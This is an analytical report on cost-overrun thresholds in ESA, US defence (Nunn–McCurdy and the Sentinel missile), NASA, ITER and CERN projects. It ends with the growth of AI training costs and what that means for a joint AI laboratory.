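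Governments can also move money between programmes. In 2025 the United Kingdom moved 77.76 million euros from TRUTHS, a planned climate satellite, to other Earth observation work. In 2022 it had subscribed 178 million euros to the satellite, out of total subscriptions of 201 million. If its subscription had not changed since then, the country withdrew about 44 per cent of its contribution. A transfer does not require an overrun, so this one may not have been a response to cost growth. The other participants must approve a transfer if their rules call for it.

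A transfer is much easier on ESA than a withdrawal, because the agency keeps the money. It is also easier on the government, whose companies can compete for work in the programmes that receive the money. The satellite that loses the funding still needs another source.

ESA also still divides programmes into phases. In ESA's part of the European Union's secure communications network, the 2022 contributions to the second phase of one element would become binding only when the participants voted to start that phase. Some commitments remain provisional after the ministerial meeting. All of Norway's 2025 contributions were ad referendum, with confirmation due by the end of December, and so were parts of Belgium's.

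### Does the rule make 120 per cent the expected price?

Critics of such a rule can argue that it shows managers how much they can overspend. No state can leave over a 19 per cent overrun, so a manager who wants a better engine has little reason to stop at 5 per cent. Contractors can reason the same way.

The Ariane 5 Declaration lends this some support. Its participants allowed ESA to call up another 20 per cent of the preparatory programme's envelope, or about 124 million accounting units, to pay for overruns on work begun under that programme. Once governments have agreed to supply the extra money, it starts to look like part of the programme's price.

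Under Annex III, managers need a revised envelope before they can spend any of the 20 per cent, and two-thirds of the participating states must vote for each annual budget. Under the 1987 Declarations, managers also had to explain the likely overrun before the states voted on the budget that would pay for it. The states could refuse and demand a simpler design. The weakness is that an outvoted state must still pay its share of the increase. It is therefore sensible for a finance ministry to plan for 120 per cent, even if managers cannot count on receiving it.

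If managers treated 120 per cent as the price, many programmes would probably finish just below it. Columbus was 14.2 per cent over in 1991, which fits that pattern, but Hermes was 40 per cent over, and ExoMars's spending limit was 54 per cent above the 2005 figure even after governments had refused to pay for the full upgrade. Three troubled programmes are too few to settle the question. A proper test would compare the final cost of every optional programme with its initial envelope, after removing inflation and work that states added later.

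The same cases are also poor evidence that the rule disciplines managers. The threat of losing contributors did not keep Hermes or ExoMars below 120 per cent. Much of the growth came from decisions that managers did not make alone. Scientists demanded a larger ExoMars rover, and member states delayed their payments to spend less in the early years of Columbus, which added costs that managers could not prevent.

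The rule probably does more to restrain the governments that most want a programme. While the cost of Hermes stayed below the 120 per cent limit, France could outvote a reluctant partner if enough small states supported it. Above the limit, that partner could leave, and to keep it France would have to offer a cheaper design, a smaller share of the cost or more of the work. The threat to leave is believable only if the partner can accept the consequences. For Germany in 1991, leaving meant risking its other projects with France.

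## Overrun thresholds in United States law: weapons programmes and NASA

When the United States builds a missile or a space telescope for itself, it pays alone, so no partner can leave if the cost grows. Its overrun rules divide power between the department that runs a programme and the Congress that funds it. Congress has used the main rule for more than forty years, and auditors have counted what happened when programmes crossed its thresholds. Congress rewrote the rule in 2006 because rebaselining let programmes avoid those thresholds.

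The Nunn–McCurdy Act, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, sets cost-overrun thresholds for the Defense Department's largest programmes. These are programmes expected to cost more than about $3.1 billion to buy or $525 million to research and develop, in 2020 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

At first the law only required reports. Congress made it permanent in 1982, after large overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile. McCurdy assumed that the prospect of bad publicity would make senior officials ask whether a programme was worth its new price. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, also records that Senator John Tower, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, objected that such reports were like "closing the gate after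 the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

### Two thresholds and two baselines

The law applies to the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft or missile, not to the programme's total cost. The U.S. Code sets two thresholds for growth in that cost, both measured in constant dollars to exclude inflation.

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
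|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Notice to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Termination, unless the Secretary of Defense certifies the programme |

Reaching either percentage counts as a breach. After a significant breach, the department is required only to explain the increase to Congress and name the people responsible for managing the programme and controlling its cost.

A critical breach starts a review. The Secretary must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, of finishing a modified version and of buying something else. Under the U.S. Code, he must then terminate the programme unless he certifies five things to Congress in writing:

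- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The Pentagon's independent cost office finds the new estimate reasonable.
- The programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management can control the cost.

The fourth certification requires the department to consider which programmes will lose funding to cover the overrun, and the department must later report which ones did. CERN faced the same kind of choice over the LHC in 2002.

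The Secretary must restructure a certified programme to deal with the root cause. The Secretary must also cancel its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase of development or production. Managers cannot sign new contracts or extend old ones until they get a new approval, but the official who grants approvals can make exceptions for work needed for the restructuring.

In 2009, Congress added the presumption of termination, the root-cause review and the loss of milestone approval. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, Congress in December 2025 removed the Secretary's duty to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a military panel that reviews what new weapons must be able to do.

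Two law firms have given different accounts of another section of the 2025 act. Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that it raised the dollar threshold for major defence programmes, which would leave fewer programmes under Nunn–McCurdy. McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* described it as raising the thresholds for "major systems", a separate category with lower dollar thresholds.

### Why Congress added the original baseline

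Under the 1982 act, officials generally measured growth in unit cost from the previous year's annual report, so a programme's unit cost could rise by 14 per cent a year and almost double in five years without reaching the 15 per cent threshold. From 1994 they measured growth from a formal baseline, but the department could revise that baseline.

Suppose an aircraft has a baseline cost of 100 million dollars. Its cost rises to 114 million, and managers adopt that figure as the new baseline. The cost then rises to 131 million, a further increase of 14.9 per cent. Neither increase reaches the 15 per cent threshold, so Congress is not notified, although the aircraft now costs 31 per cent more than the original baseline.

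The 2006 amendment kept the test against the current baseline and added a second test against the original. In the example, the second increase now brings cumulative growth above the 30 per cent threshold. The European Space Agency's rule also counts cumulative growth, but has a single threshold of 20 per cent.

The new test immediately put eleven more programmes in breach, according to the Congressional Research Service. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, the first to use the test, 13 of them against the original baseline. Congress had not previously been notified of how far these programmes' costs had risen since the start, and the new breaches did not mean that costs had suddenly jumped.

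The original baseline is not completely fixed, because the department may replace it after a critical breach.

### What unit cost catches and misses

Unit cost can rise simply because the department buys fewer units. Suppose it spends 2,000 million dollars developing an aircraft and plans to buy 100 of them at 80 million each. The total is 10,000 million, or 100 million per aircraft. If it then buys only 50, the total falls to 6,000 million but the unit cost rises to 120 million. This 20 per cent rise is a significant breach, even though the programme costs 40 per cent less.

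Something similar happened to the Small Diameter Bomb. The department cut its order from 24,000 to 12,600, and the price of each bomb fell from 24,000 to 23,000 dollars. But the department had to spread the development cost over fewer bombs, so the unit cost rose by 17 per cent. When the Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264, the unit cost rose by nearly 200 per cent, while the programme's total cost fell by 36 per cent.

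In the defence authorisation act for 2012, Congress let programmes like these keep their milestone approval after a critical breach. The exemption applies only if, without the change in quantity, unit cost would have grown by no more than 5 per cent over the current baseline, or 10 per cent over the original. It doesn't apply if the department cut the order because of rising costs or delays, which is a sensible condition because buying fewer units is a common response to an overrun.

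Managers can also avoid a breach by changing how many units they buy. According to a media report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Marine Corps cut its planned purchase of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and the programme manager said this was to avoid a critical breach. A smaller order normally raises unit cost, and would lower it only if the cancelled helicopters cost more than the programme's average unit.

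Measuring unit cost also misses some real overruns. In 2009 GAO applied the percentages for the original baseline to research and development costs alone and found 13 more programmes that would have been in breach, nine of them critically. By 2016 the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown in cost by more than 20 per cent, but the class as a whole had not reached a threshold. The law also excludes the cost of operating and maintaining weapons, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of lifetime cost.

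The department also calculates the cost growth itself. In 2005 the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost of buying its Global Hawk drone had grown by 18 per cent. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) found that the Air Force had left out 400.6 million dollars of known costs. With those included, the growth was 31 per cent, enough to require certification.

### The record since 1997

Breaches became less common after the late 2000s. The periods in this table overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

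| Period | Breaches | Of which critical | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 (GAO) | 74 | 39 | 5.7 |
| 2007–2015 (Congressional Research Service) | 37 | 24 | 4.1 |
| Ten years from 2012 (Congressional Research Service) | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |

Between 1997 and 2009, 47 of 134 major programmes had a breach, and 18 of them had more than one. A missile-warning satellite programme, the Space Based Infrared System High, had four. GAO reported in 2003 that the programme had started development too early and on overly optimistic assumptions.

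Few programmes were cancelled after a critical breach. GAO found two that the department did not certify after such a breach, a Navy missile defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008. The Congressional Research Service adds two cancelled after Congress introduced the presumption of termination, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of military radios. GAO thought it unclear whether the breach caused the VH-71's cancellation. Even if all four count, they came from roughly fifty critical breaches between 1997 and 2015.

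The timing of the breaches helps to explain this. Nearly 40 per cent of the breaches GAO counted came after the decision to start production, as did 20 of the 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015. By then the department has paid for most of the development, so cancelling saves only the cost of the units it has not yet bought. CERN was in a similar position with the LHC in 2001.

The procedure is also slow. Up to 255 days can pass from when a manager first reasonably believes that a critical breach has occurred to the Secretary's certification, or 285 if the report has to wait for the President's budget. The office that analyses root causes, however, has to deliver its findings within a 60-day review, and it was short of staff when it was new in 2010 (RAND, 2014).

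The reviews produced better explanations than the programmes had given. The department first blamed the DDG-1000 destroyer's breach on a cut from ten ships to three. The root-cause review found that the ship also depended on ten new technologies, four of them immature when the programme began. The Apache Block III helicopter programme blamed its breach on adding 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than upgraded old ones. The reviewers found that the programme would have had a critical breach even without the new aircraft.

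### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the nuclear missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. In September 2020 the Pentagon gave it Milestone B approval, which allowed full engineering development to begin. The programme's estimated cost was then 77.7 billion dollars.

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the unit cost of the Sentinel missile had grown by at least 37 per cent, past the critical threshold of 25 per cent. By July, after a review, the Pentagon estimated that the programme would cost 140.9 billion dollars, 81 per cent above the 2020 figure, even assuming changes to make it cheaper. Without those changes the total was heading for about 160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

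Much of the increase came from construction. Sentinel needs silos and launch centres across the Great Plains, and the Air Force has to replace more than 600 facilities in five states. An estimate focused mainly on the missile could easily have understated construction costs.

The Pentagon certified the programme in July 2024 on the grounds that it was too important to national security to cancel, but revoked its Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure it. The Air Force and its contractors meanwhile kept working on the missile, launch systems and command centres, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). The programme therefore went on spending without an approved total, as ITER did after 2024.

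In February 2026 the Air Force said it would finish restructuring Sentinel and obtain a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year. It expected the first missiles to be ready for use in the early 2030s instead of 2029. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that a GAO review that month estimated the cost at "at least" 141 billion dollars and found that the contractor had still not settled the software design. The old Minuteman missiles may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned.

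Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer* reported that a general in charge of the programme had told senators a new cost estimate would be complete in the summer. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) reported that the new figures were not ready. The Air Force had, however, stacked a complete inert missile upright and planned flight tests for 2027, according to Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. GAO's February review had put the first flight in March 2028.

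### Is certification a formality?

Critics think the Secretary's certification means little. In *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complains that the Secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overrun. It wants continuation to require explicit approval from Congress. POGO's *Amend Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* also asks for a shorter timetable, so that Congress can step in early enough to affect the outcome.

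Plenty of evidence supports them. The department that wants the weapon also decides whether it is essential, and its certifications repeat the exact words of the statute. Of the 18 programmes with repeated breaches up to 2009, only the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter was not certified. The F-35 fighter survived even though its estimated cost per aircraft had risen from 50 million to 92.4 million dollars, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

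But a low number of cancellations is weak evidence on its own. If most breaches come late, honest reviewers will often conclude that finishing is cheaper than starting again. Repeated breaches are better evidence for the critics, because each certification was supposed to confirm that the managers could control the cost.

Defenders of the law can argue that it prompts officials to act before a breach. The military's Joint Staff introduced a "trip wire" that triggers a review of some programmes when costs grow 10 per cent over the current baseline or 25 per cent over the original. Officials told GAO in 2011 that it was too early to know whether this prevented critical breaches, though they thought it could. The Department of Defense also opposes notifying Congress at the first sign of trouble, because senior leaders may still be able to cut costs or reduce the programme's scope. That argument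 holds only if leaders do act as a breach approaches.

The fall from 5.7 breaches a year to 2.4 fits this view but has other possible causes. The Congressional Research Service lists tighter budgets, better cost estimates, fewer new programmes and the cancellation of troubled ones, and says few analysts credit the Nunn–McCurdy Act. The AH-1Z case shows that a manager can respond to the threat by changing the order instead of controlling the cost.

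The threat seems to change behaviour near a threshold, but nobody has shown that it makes weapons cheaper. Its clearest effects come after certification. GAO saw Sentinel's breach as a chance to correct earlier mistakes in the design and requirements. The Air Force would probably not have reopened the design and requirements on this scale if Sentinel had kept its Milestone B approval.

### NASA needs a vote

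Congress kept the final decision on NASA overruns under a 2005 rule that is now section 30104 of title 51 of the U.S. Code. The rule covers programmes with an expected lifetime cost above 250 million dollars. It is based on total development cost, so a change in the number of units cannot distort the result.

NASA's Administrator must report to Congress if a programme's development cost is likely to exceed the baseline by 15 per cent or more, or if a milestone is likely to slip by six months or more. An Administrator who wants to continue the programme must also have the alternatives analysed. If the overrun is above 30 per cent, then from 18 months after that report NASA may spend money on the programme only to close it down, unless Congress has authorised it to continue.

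For a spacecraft with a baseline development cost of $1 billion, the report is due when the cost reaches $1.15 billion, and the 18-month deadline applies if it exceeds $1.3 billion. If Congress does nothing, the programme ends. But a weapons programme can continue without a vote on the breach if the Secretary has certified it.

An appropriation for the specific programme meets the requirement for authorisation, so members of Congress may approve the continuation as one line in a very large budget bill. NASA then submits a new baseline.

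The James Webb Space Telescope far exceeded the 30 per cent threshold. In 2009 NASA had set its total cost at about 5.0 billion dollars, with a launch in 2014. The 2011 plan raised the total to about 8.8 billion dollars and moved the launch to 2018. The development cost alone had more than doubled. In July 2011, House appropriators proposed giving the telescope no money. The final budget law funded it but capped the cost of designing and building it at 8 billion dollars.

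In 2018 NASA reported that it would exceed the cap, with a new total of 9.66 billion dollars, about 9 per cent above the 2011 plan. The 30 per cent rule would not have required a vote for growth of that size, but the cap did. Congress raised the cap in early 2019, and the telescope launched in December 2021.

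## When a cost threshold gives states control and when it does not

NASA could not exceed the cost cap on the Webb telescope until Congress voted to raise it. CERN's managers had no cost threshold in 2001. But a percentage limit on overruns gives funders little control by itself. They also have to settle which costs count, which baseline to measure from and what happens if they cannot agree.

| Arrangement | Cost counted | Baseline | Who measures | Effect of crossing the line | If nobody decides |
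|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC in 2001 | Materials, without salaries | 1996 budget | CERN's managers | None, as there was no threshold | Work continues |
| ITER | Cash, plus components at agreed values | Latest total approved by the Council | ITER Organization | All seven members must approve a higher total | Work continues on annual budgets |
| ESA optional programmes | Whole programme, without price changes | Initial envelope, or the one revised after the definition phase | ESA and the participating states | Above 20%, any state may withdraw | Every state stays in and pays |
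| US weapons (critical breach) | Cost per unit, in constant dollars | Current baseline (25%) and original baseline (50%) | The military service buying the weapon | The Secretary of Defense must certify the programme or end it | The programme should end |
| NASA | Development cost | Approved baseline | NASA | Above 30%, Congress has 18 months to authorise the programme | NASA may spend money only on closing it down |

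### How much money is still uncommitted

The states approved the invented laboratory at 1,000 million and think it is worth 1,100 million. A 20 per cent threshold would apply when the forecast reaches 1,200 million. At that point, stopping makes sense only if the remaining cost exceeds 1,100 million, so the states must have committed less than 100 million. If the forecast reaches 1,500 million, stopping makes sense as long as they have committed less than 400 million.

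In general, states should stop a project only if the share of the original cost they have committed is smaller than the cost growth minus the margin by which the project's value exceeds its original cost. Here that margin is 10 per cent, so a 20 per cent threshold can lead to a sensible cancellation only very early in a project, before states have committed 10 per cent of the original cost.

By this test it was much too late to stop the LHC. Its full overrun was about 33 per cent, so even if the member states had valued the collider at no more than its original cost, stopping would have made sense only before they had committed a third of that cost. They had already committed about 70 per cent. The first phase of Hermes committed only 12 per cent of the original budget, and the cost had risen by about 40 per cent, so its funders had good reason to stop unless they thought the spaceplane was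 worth at least 28 per cent more than its original price.

American weapons programmes tend to cross their thresholds late. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think most of their cost growth has happened during engineering development. Yet more than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 came later, in production. Some of these breaches followed cuts in the number of units, but the pattern suggests that some programmes were in trouble well before their official figures showed it.

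States can get an earlier decision by applying the threshold to the forecast cost and approving the money in phases. ESA did both in 1987, and its members gave up Hermes before paying for full development. Dividing a project into phases helps only if the first phase ends before most of the money is committed, and ITER's first phase will probably end too late for that.

### How easily managers can reset the baseline

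If states measure each overrun from the last approved cost, they can allow far more growth than they intended. With a 20 per cent threshold, a project approved at 1,000 million can reach 1,728 million in three successive increases without crossing the threshold. A lower threshold does not prevent this if managers reset the baseline more often. With a 10 per cent threshold and six resets, the cost could grow by 77 per cent.

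The American rule for weapons programmes limits the effect of rebaselining by measuring cost growth from the original baseline as well as the current one. Two successive increases of 15 per cent compound to 32 per cent, which exceeds the 30 per cent limit for a significant breach, and two of 25 per cent compound to 56 per cent, which exceeds the 50 per cent limit for a critical one. A programme can therefore use almost two full allowances before it reaches the limit set from the original baseline.

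This remedy made more overruns visible, but it is incomplete because the department may replace the original baseline after a critical breach. If a programme breached at exactly 25 per cent three times and reset its baseline each time, its unit cost would almost double. But each reset would follow a review and a report to Congress, so lawmakers would at least know about it.

Another objection to thresholds is that managers will pad the first estimate. If they expect to spend 1,000 million but ask for 1,100 million, a 20 per cent threshold rises from 1,200 to 1,320 million. The states also tie up money they could have used elsewhere.

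At the start of a project, managers have a strong reason to underestimate the cost rather than pad the budget, because states may reject a high estimate. The first budgets for the LHC and ITER were both too low. Padding is a greater danger when managers rebaseline a project that is already under way, because the states are then unlikely to cancel it and the managers want a target they can meet. Padding may be one reason for ITER's good results against its 2024 baseline.

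States can reduce the incentive to pad by approving a realistic contingency openly and controlling its release, as CERN did after 2002.

### Who measures the cost

Each American military service measures the unit costs of its own programmes every quarter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the service's acquisition executive decides whether those costs have breached the limit, and the Department of Defense then has 45 days to notify Congress. The decision therefore rests with an official of the service that wants the weapon. Auditors found that the Air Force had left out enough of the Global Hawk drone's costs to avoid a critical breach.

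ITER has more outside scrutiny. According to ITER, a Financial Audit Board audits its annual accounts, and the Council appoints a Management Assessor every two years to assess the organisation's management. But the accounts value components at agreed prices, so auditors can confirm that the accounts are accurate without learning what members spent on the components. To measure an overrun, an auditor would also need the domestic agencies' contracts and forecasts.

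Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports the European Court of Auditors' 2025 findings on Europe's costs. The court is independent of both ITER and its European agency, Fusion for Energy. The EU and the agency's other funders must find an extra 4.2 billion euros for the new baseline, about three-quarters of the 5.61 billion that the EU was contributing for 2021–27. The auditors warned that Euratom might not be able to keep paying such sums, and said the agency was not adequately tracking the new legal, technical and financial risks.

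Fusion for Energy acknowledged the risks but replied that the new design would also reduce some important costs. The auditors' warning came about a year after the ITER Council had endorsed the baseline's overall approach, and they had no power to stop the work. Their report gave governments better information, but governments could use it only if they still had a decision to make.

Managers can also choose measures that make their work look good. Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) reports a milestone-based schedule index of 91 per cent and calls the agency's performance "very strong" because the index exceeded the annual objective. If 100 per cent means meeting every milestone on time, the agency beat its objective while falling behind its plan. The agency has since introduced earned-value monitoring aligned with ITER's baseline, which should make its figures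 easier to compare with ITER's.

A strict threshold can make honest reporting less likely. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues write in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that people on large projects often hide bad news for as long as they can, so estimates jump suddenly when construction is well advanced. A manager who expects to lose the project at a 20 per cent overrun has more reason to hide bad news than one who expects only a review.

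Managers can also stay below a threshold by cutting parts of the project without announcing it. If the forecast for the invented laboratory is 1,210 million, dropping instruments worth 15 million brings it back under a 20 per cent limit. The cost report then looks acceptable even though the laboratory will be less useful to scientists.

CERN addresses both problems by holding regular outside reviews, whether or not costs have risen, as it does for the High-Luminosity LHC. Managers may still be tempted to hide bad news, but they cannot avoid a review by keeping the forecast just below a threshold.

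### What happens if nobody decides

The rule for what happens without an agreement determines who has to persuade whom. Suppose ten states split the cost of the hypothetical laboratory equally. At the end of year five they still have 550 million to pay, or 55 million each, and the finished laboratory would be worth 110 million to each of them.

If the project stops unless all ten states agree to continue, any one state can refuse until the others pay its share. The other nine would then each pay about 61 million and still gain 49 million from finishing. But every state can make the same threat, so the project may stop even though all ten want to finish it.

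If a project that exceeds its cost threshold must stop unless a majority of states agrees to continue, no single state can block it. Its supporters still have to win a vote, as they do under NASA's rule. That rule gives Congress real power, but Congress can use that power to continue a very expensive project, as it did with the Webb telescope.

If each state has the right to leave, a state can credibly threaten to do so only if it values the finished laboratory at less than the 55 million it still owes. The right is therefore most useful to states that have lost interest or run short of money.

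If work continues without approval of the new cost total, a state that objects gains little by refusing to approve it. It can still pay less cash, as some of ITER's members have done, but this slows the project without settling what it should cost.

The American rule for weapons is weaker than it looks in the table, because one official, whose department usually wants the weapon, can stop a program from being cancelled. The rule therefore gives Congress much less power than the rule for NASA does.

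A serious drawback of exit rights is that they shift costs to the states that stay, and this may drive out states that would have accepted the original bill. Suppose the least interested of the ten states values the finished laboratory at 50 million and leaves instead of paying 55 million. The other nine must now pay 61 million each, so a state that values the laboratory at 60 million leaves too. Each remaining state's share then rises to 69 million, and to 79 million if a third state leaves.

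ESA's stricter exit terms limit this damage, but they also reduce what a departing state saves, so its threat to leave is less credible. ITER's terms are even stricter and give an unhappy member almost no bargaining power over construction costs.

A wave of departures is a possibility, not an inevitable result. When Norway left Hermes, the larger participants stayed.

### How long a decision takes

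Even a well-designed rule gives states little control if the project spends most of its remaining money while they are deciding.

| Project | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | Cost review begins, March 2001 | Council endorses a new plan, December 2002 | 21 |
| ITER | New Director-General takes office, October 2022 | Council endorses the overall approach, November 2024 | 25 |
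| ITER, total cost | October 2022 | No approval announced by June 2026 | More than 44 |
| Sentinel, certification | Air Force reports the breach, January 2024 | Pentagon certifies the programme, July 2024 | 6 |
| Sentinel, new milestone approval | January 2024 | Expected by the end of 2026 | About 35 |

These figures are only a rough guide because their starting points differ. Pietro Barabaschi had been working on a realistic timeline for ITER since he took office, according to NucNet, and he said in 2023 that the project would miss its 2025 date. Counted from the discovery of the leaking pipes in late 2021, the interval would be about three years. ITER (2025) called the Council's endorsement "a favourable conclusion" to the replanning, but the governments had still not announced what they would pay.

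A council's approval may not be the last step either. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ITER Council approved the schedule for the previous baseline in June 2016, but that the members, including some countries' budget authorities, still had to approve it. A rule that gives the council three months to decide will not work if a national parliament needs a year.

The invented laboratory spends 120 million a year. If its states took 21 months to decide, as CERN did, it would spend another 210 million in the meantime. The 550 million remaining at the end of year five would fall to 340 million, some of it already under contract.

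Funders have tried to limit this by holding back money or permissions. The CERN Council's freeze led to a plan within three months, but Sentinel's contractors kept working after the Pentagon withdrew the programme's milestone approval. Pausing new contracts gives funders more time, but it leaves engineers waiting and can raise the cost.

### How large overruns become

States often choose a threshold of 20 per cent because it sounds like a large overrun. Whether it is large depends on how far the costs of similar projects have differed from their estimates.

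Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, studied 5,392 information-technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few went far over budget. The largest overrun relative to its estimate was on a small software job that cost $425,000 instead of $1,500.

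This is a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme results are far more common than in the familiar bell curve. Among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the researchers found that the overruns followed a power law. If *x* is the final cost divided by the estimate, their fitted curve implies that

P(final ratio > *x*, given that it is above 2) = (*x* / 2)^−1.3

A project that has doubled in cost therefore has a 41 per cent chance of doubling again, to four times its estimate. If it does, the chance of another doubling is still 41 per cent. If costs instead followed a bell curve centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of 50 per cent of the estimate, a project that had doubled in cost would have roughly a one in 23 million chance of doubling again.

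Averages can also mislead. Under the fitted curve, half of the projects that double in cost finish below 3.4 times their estimate, but the average for the group is about 8.7 times.

Projects reach a 20 per cent threshold well before this part of the curve. The researchers' first, rougher fit covered every project that exceeded its estimate, and implies that about a third of those that went more than 20 per cent over would at least double in cost. When a project is 20 per cent over budget, a state should therefore ask for a new estimate of the whole remaining cost, including the chance of much higher costs, rather than assume that the project will finish near that figure. A right to leave is also worth more when costs are fat-tailed, because it protects a state from a small chance of a very large bill.

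Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns come from dependencies between components, which let one fault spread to others. They simulated projects with 300 components, a few of which had links to many others. One component in each project went over budget, and the problem spread along its links. After 5,000 runs, the largest overruns again followed a power law. The simulation shows that dependencies could produce such a pattern, but not that they caused the real overruns. It also assumed that a single component could cost up to 280 times too much. ITER had a similar problem on a smaller scale when faulty pipes and warped steel forced crews to take apart a module they had already lowered into place.

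### How far to trust the data

The researchers approached 367 firms for the IT sample and only 29 supplied data, though some of those covered projects from many clients. The rest of the data came from American government agencies, and the sample has no cancelled projects. The researchers argue that firms willing to share their records probably manage projects better than most, so the true figures may be worse.

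The projects were also much smaller than the LHC, with a median estimate of 0.7 million dollars and a maximum of 593.5 million. The researchers found no significant difference between the tails for small, medium and large projects, but their sample cannot show whether the same curve describes a project costing several billion.

The paper's strongest claim is that an average overrun for IT projects does not exist. Its best-fitting curve does have an average, and the claim depends instead on separate fits to a much smaller group of extreme cases. It is therefore less secure than the finding that very large overruns are common.

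The dispute over cost overruns in large construction projects is partly about which budget to use as the baseline. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the time of contracting, because they think measuring from the budget at the decision to build inflates overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the contracting budget is right for judging contractors, but the earlier budget shows whether the people who approved the project were well informed. Governments setting a threshold need the earlier budget. In June 2001, for example, the LHC's contracts were within their estimates, yet the project was heading for a large overrun.

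The critics also say that the original sample of 258 transport projects was too small to be representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had themselves said that it was probably unrepresentative, but argued that this made overruns look smaller than they were. They are right that a small sample can still produce a statistically significant result, but significance does not correct for how projects entered the sample, and a larger sample collected in the same way could have the same bias. Outsiders cannot easily check for this because many sources supplied their data on condition of confidentiality.

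Researchers also disagree about what causes overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute them mainly to optimism and deliberate underestimates. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, say that the data behind this explanation rest on "methodological artifacts". The LHC and ITER give some support to both sides, since their first estimates were too low and their engineers also changed the designs or met unexpected faults. A threshold can be useful in either case, but what the states should do after a project crosses it depends on the cause. They should get an outside forecast if the estimate was unrealistic, and control scope more strictly if the design keeps changing.

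Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which bases an estimate on the results of similar past projects. The method works best when there are many such projects. ITER is the first of its kind, so its planners would have to compare it with either a few fusion experiments or a broader group of large nuclear or scientific projects, and the choice could greatly change the estimate.

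American weapons programmes offer a closer comparison in size. At least half of the breaches in every period counted since 1997 were critical, which suggests that overruns often continue well past the lower threshold. However, cuts in the number of units caused some of these breaches, so the counts overstate how often the programmes' total costs grew by that much.

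## Applying overrun limits to AI training costs in a joint laboratory

States that approve a collider expect to pay roughly the agreed sum, plus inflation. A joint AI laboratory would have to plan for costs that multiply every year, because developers keep training larger models. Its spending would soon exceed any fixed limit, even if its managers made no mistakes.

Developers train an AI model by doing enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and they call each large training job a run. People who want governments to share this work often propose a "CERN for AI". But CERN could spread the cost of one machine over more than a decade, while an AI laboratory that wanted to keep up with private companies would need to pay for a much bigger run almost every year.

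### How fast training costs grow

The cost of training the most advanced models is rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The amount of compute is rising faster, at fivefold a year, because chips keep improving. Since 2023 each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance every year, so a 3.5-fold rise in spending buys about 5.2 times as much compute (3.5 × 1.49).

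Older estimates of cost growth are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put growth since 2016 at 2.4-fold a year, counting chips, energy and staff, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gave a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models. These estimates may not cover the same costs or periods, so the higher recent figure does not prove that growth has sped up.

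Training costs are hardest to estimate for the newest models. In July 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

Gaps like this can make growth look slower than it is. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the cost of the most expensive known training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, which is 2.0-fold a year. But if Grok 4 set the record in July 2025 and developers have not revealed the cost of anything larger, the tenfold rise took only 28 months, or 2.7-fold a year.

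Companies' total spending on compute is growing at similar rates. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual growth at fourfold for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and threefold for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

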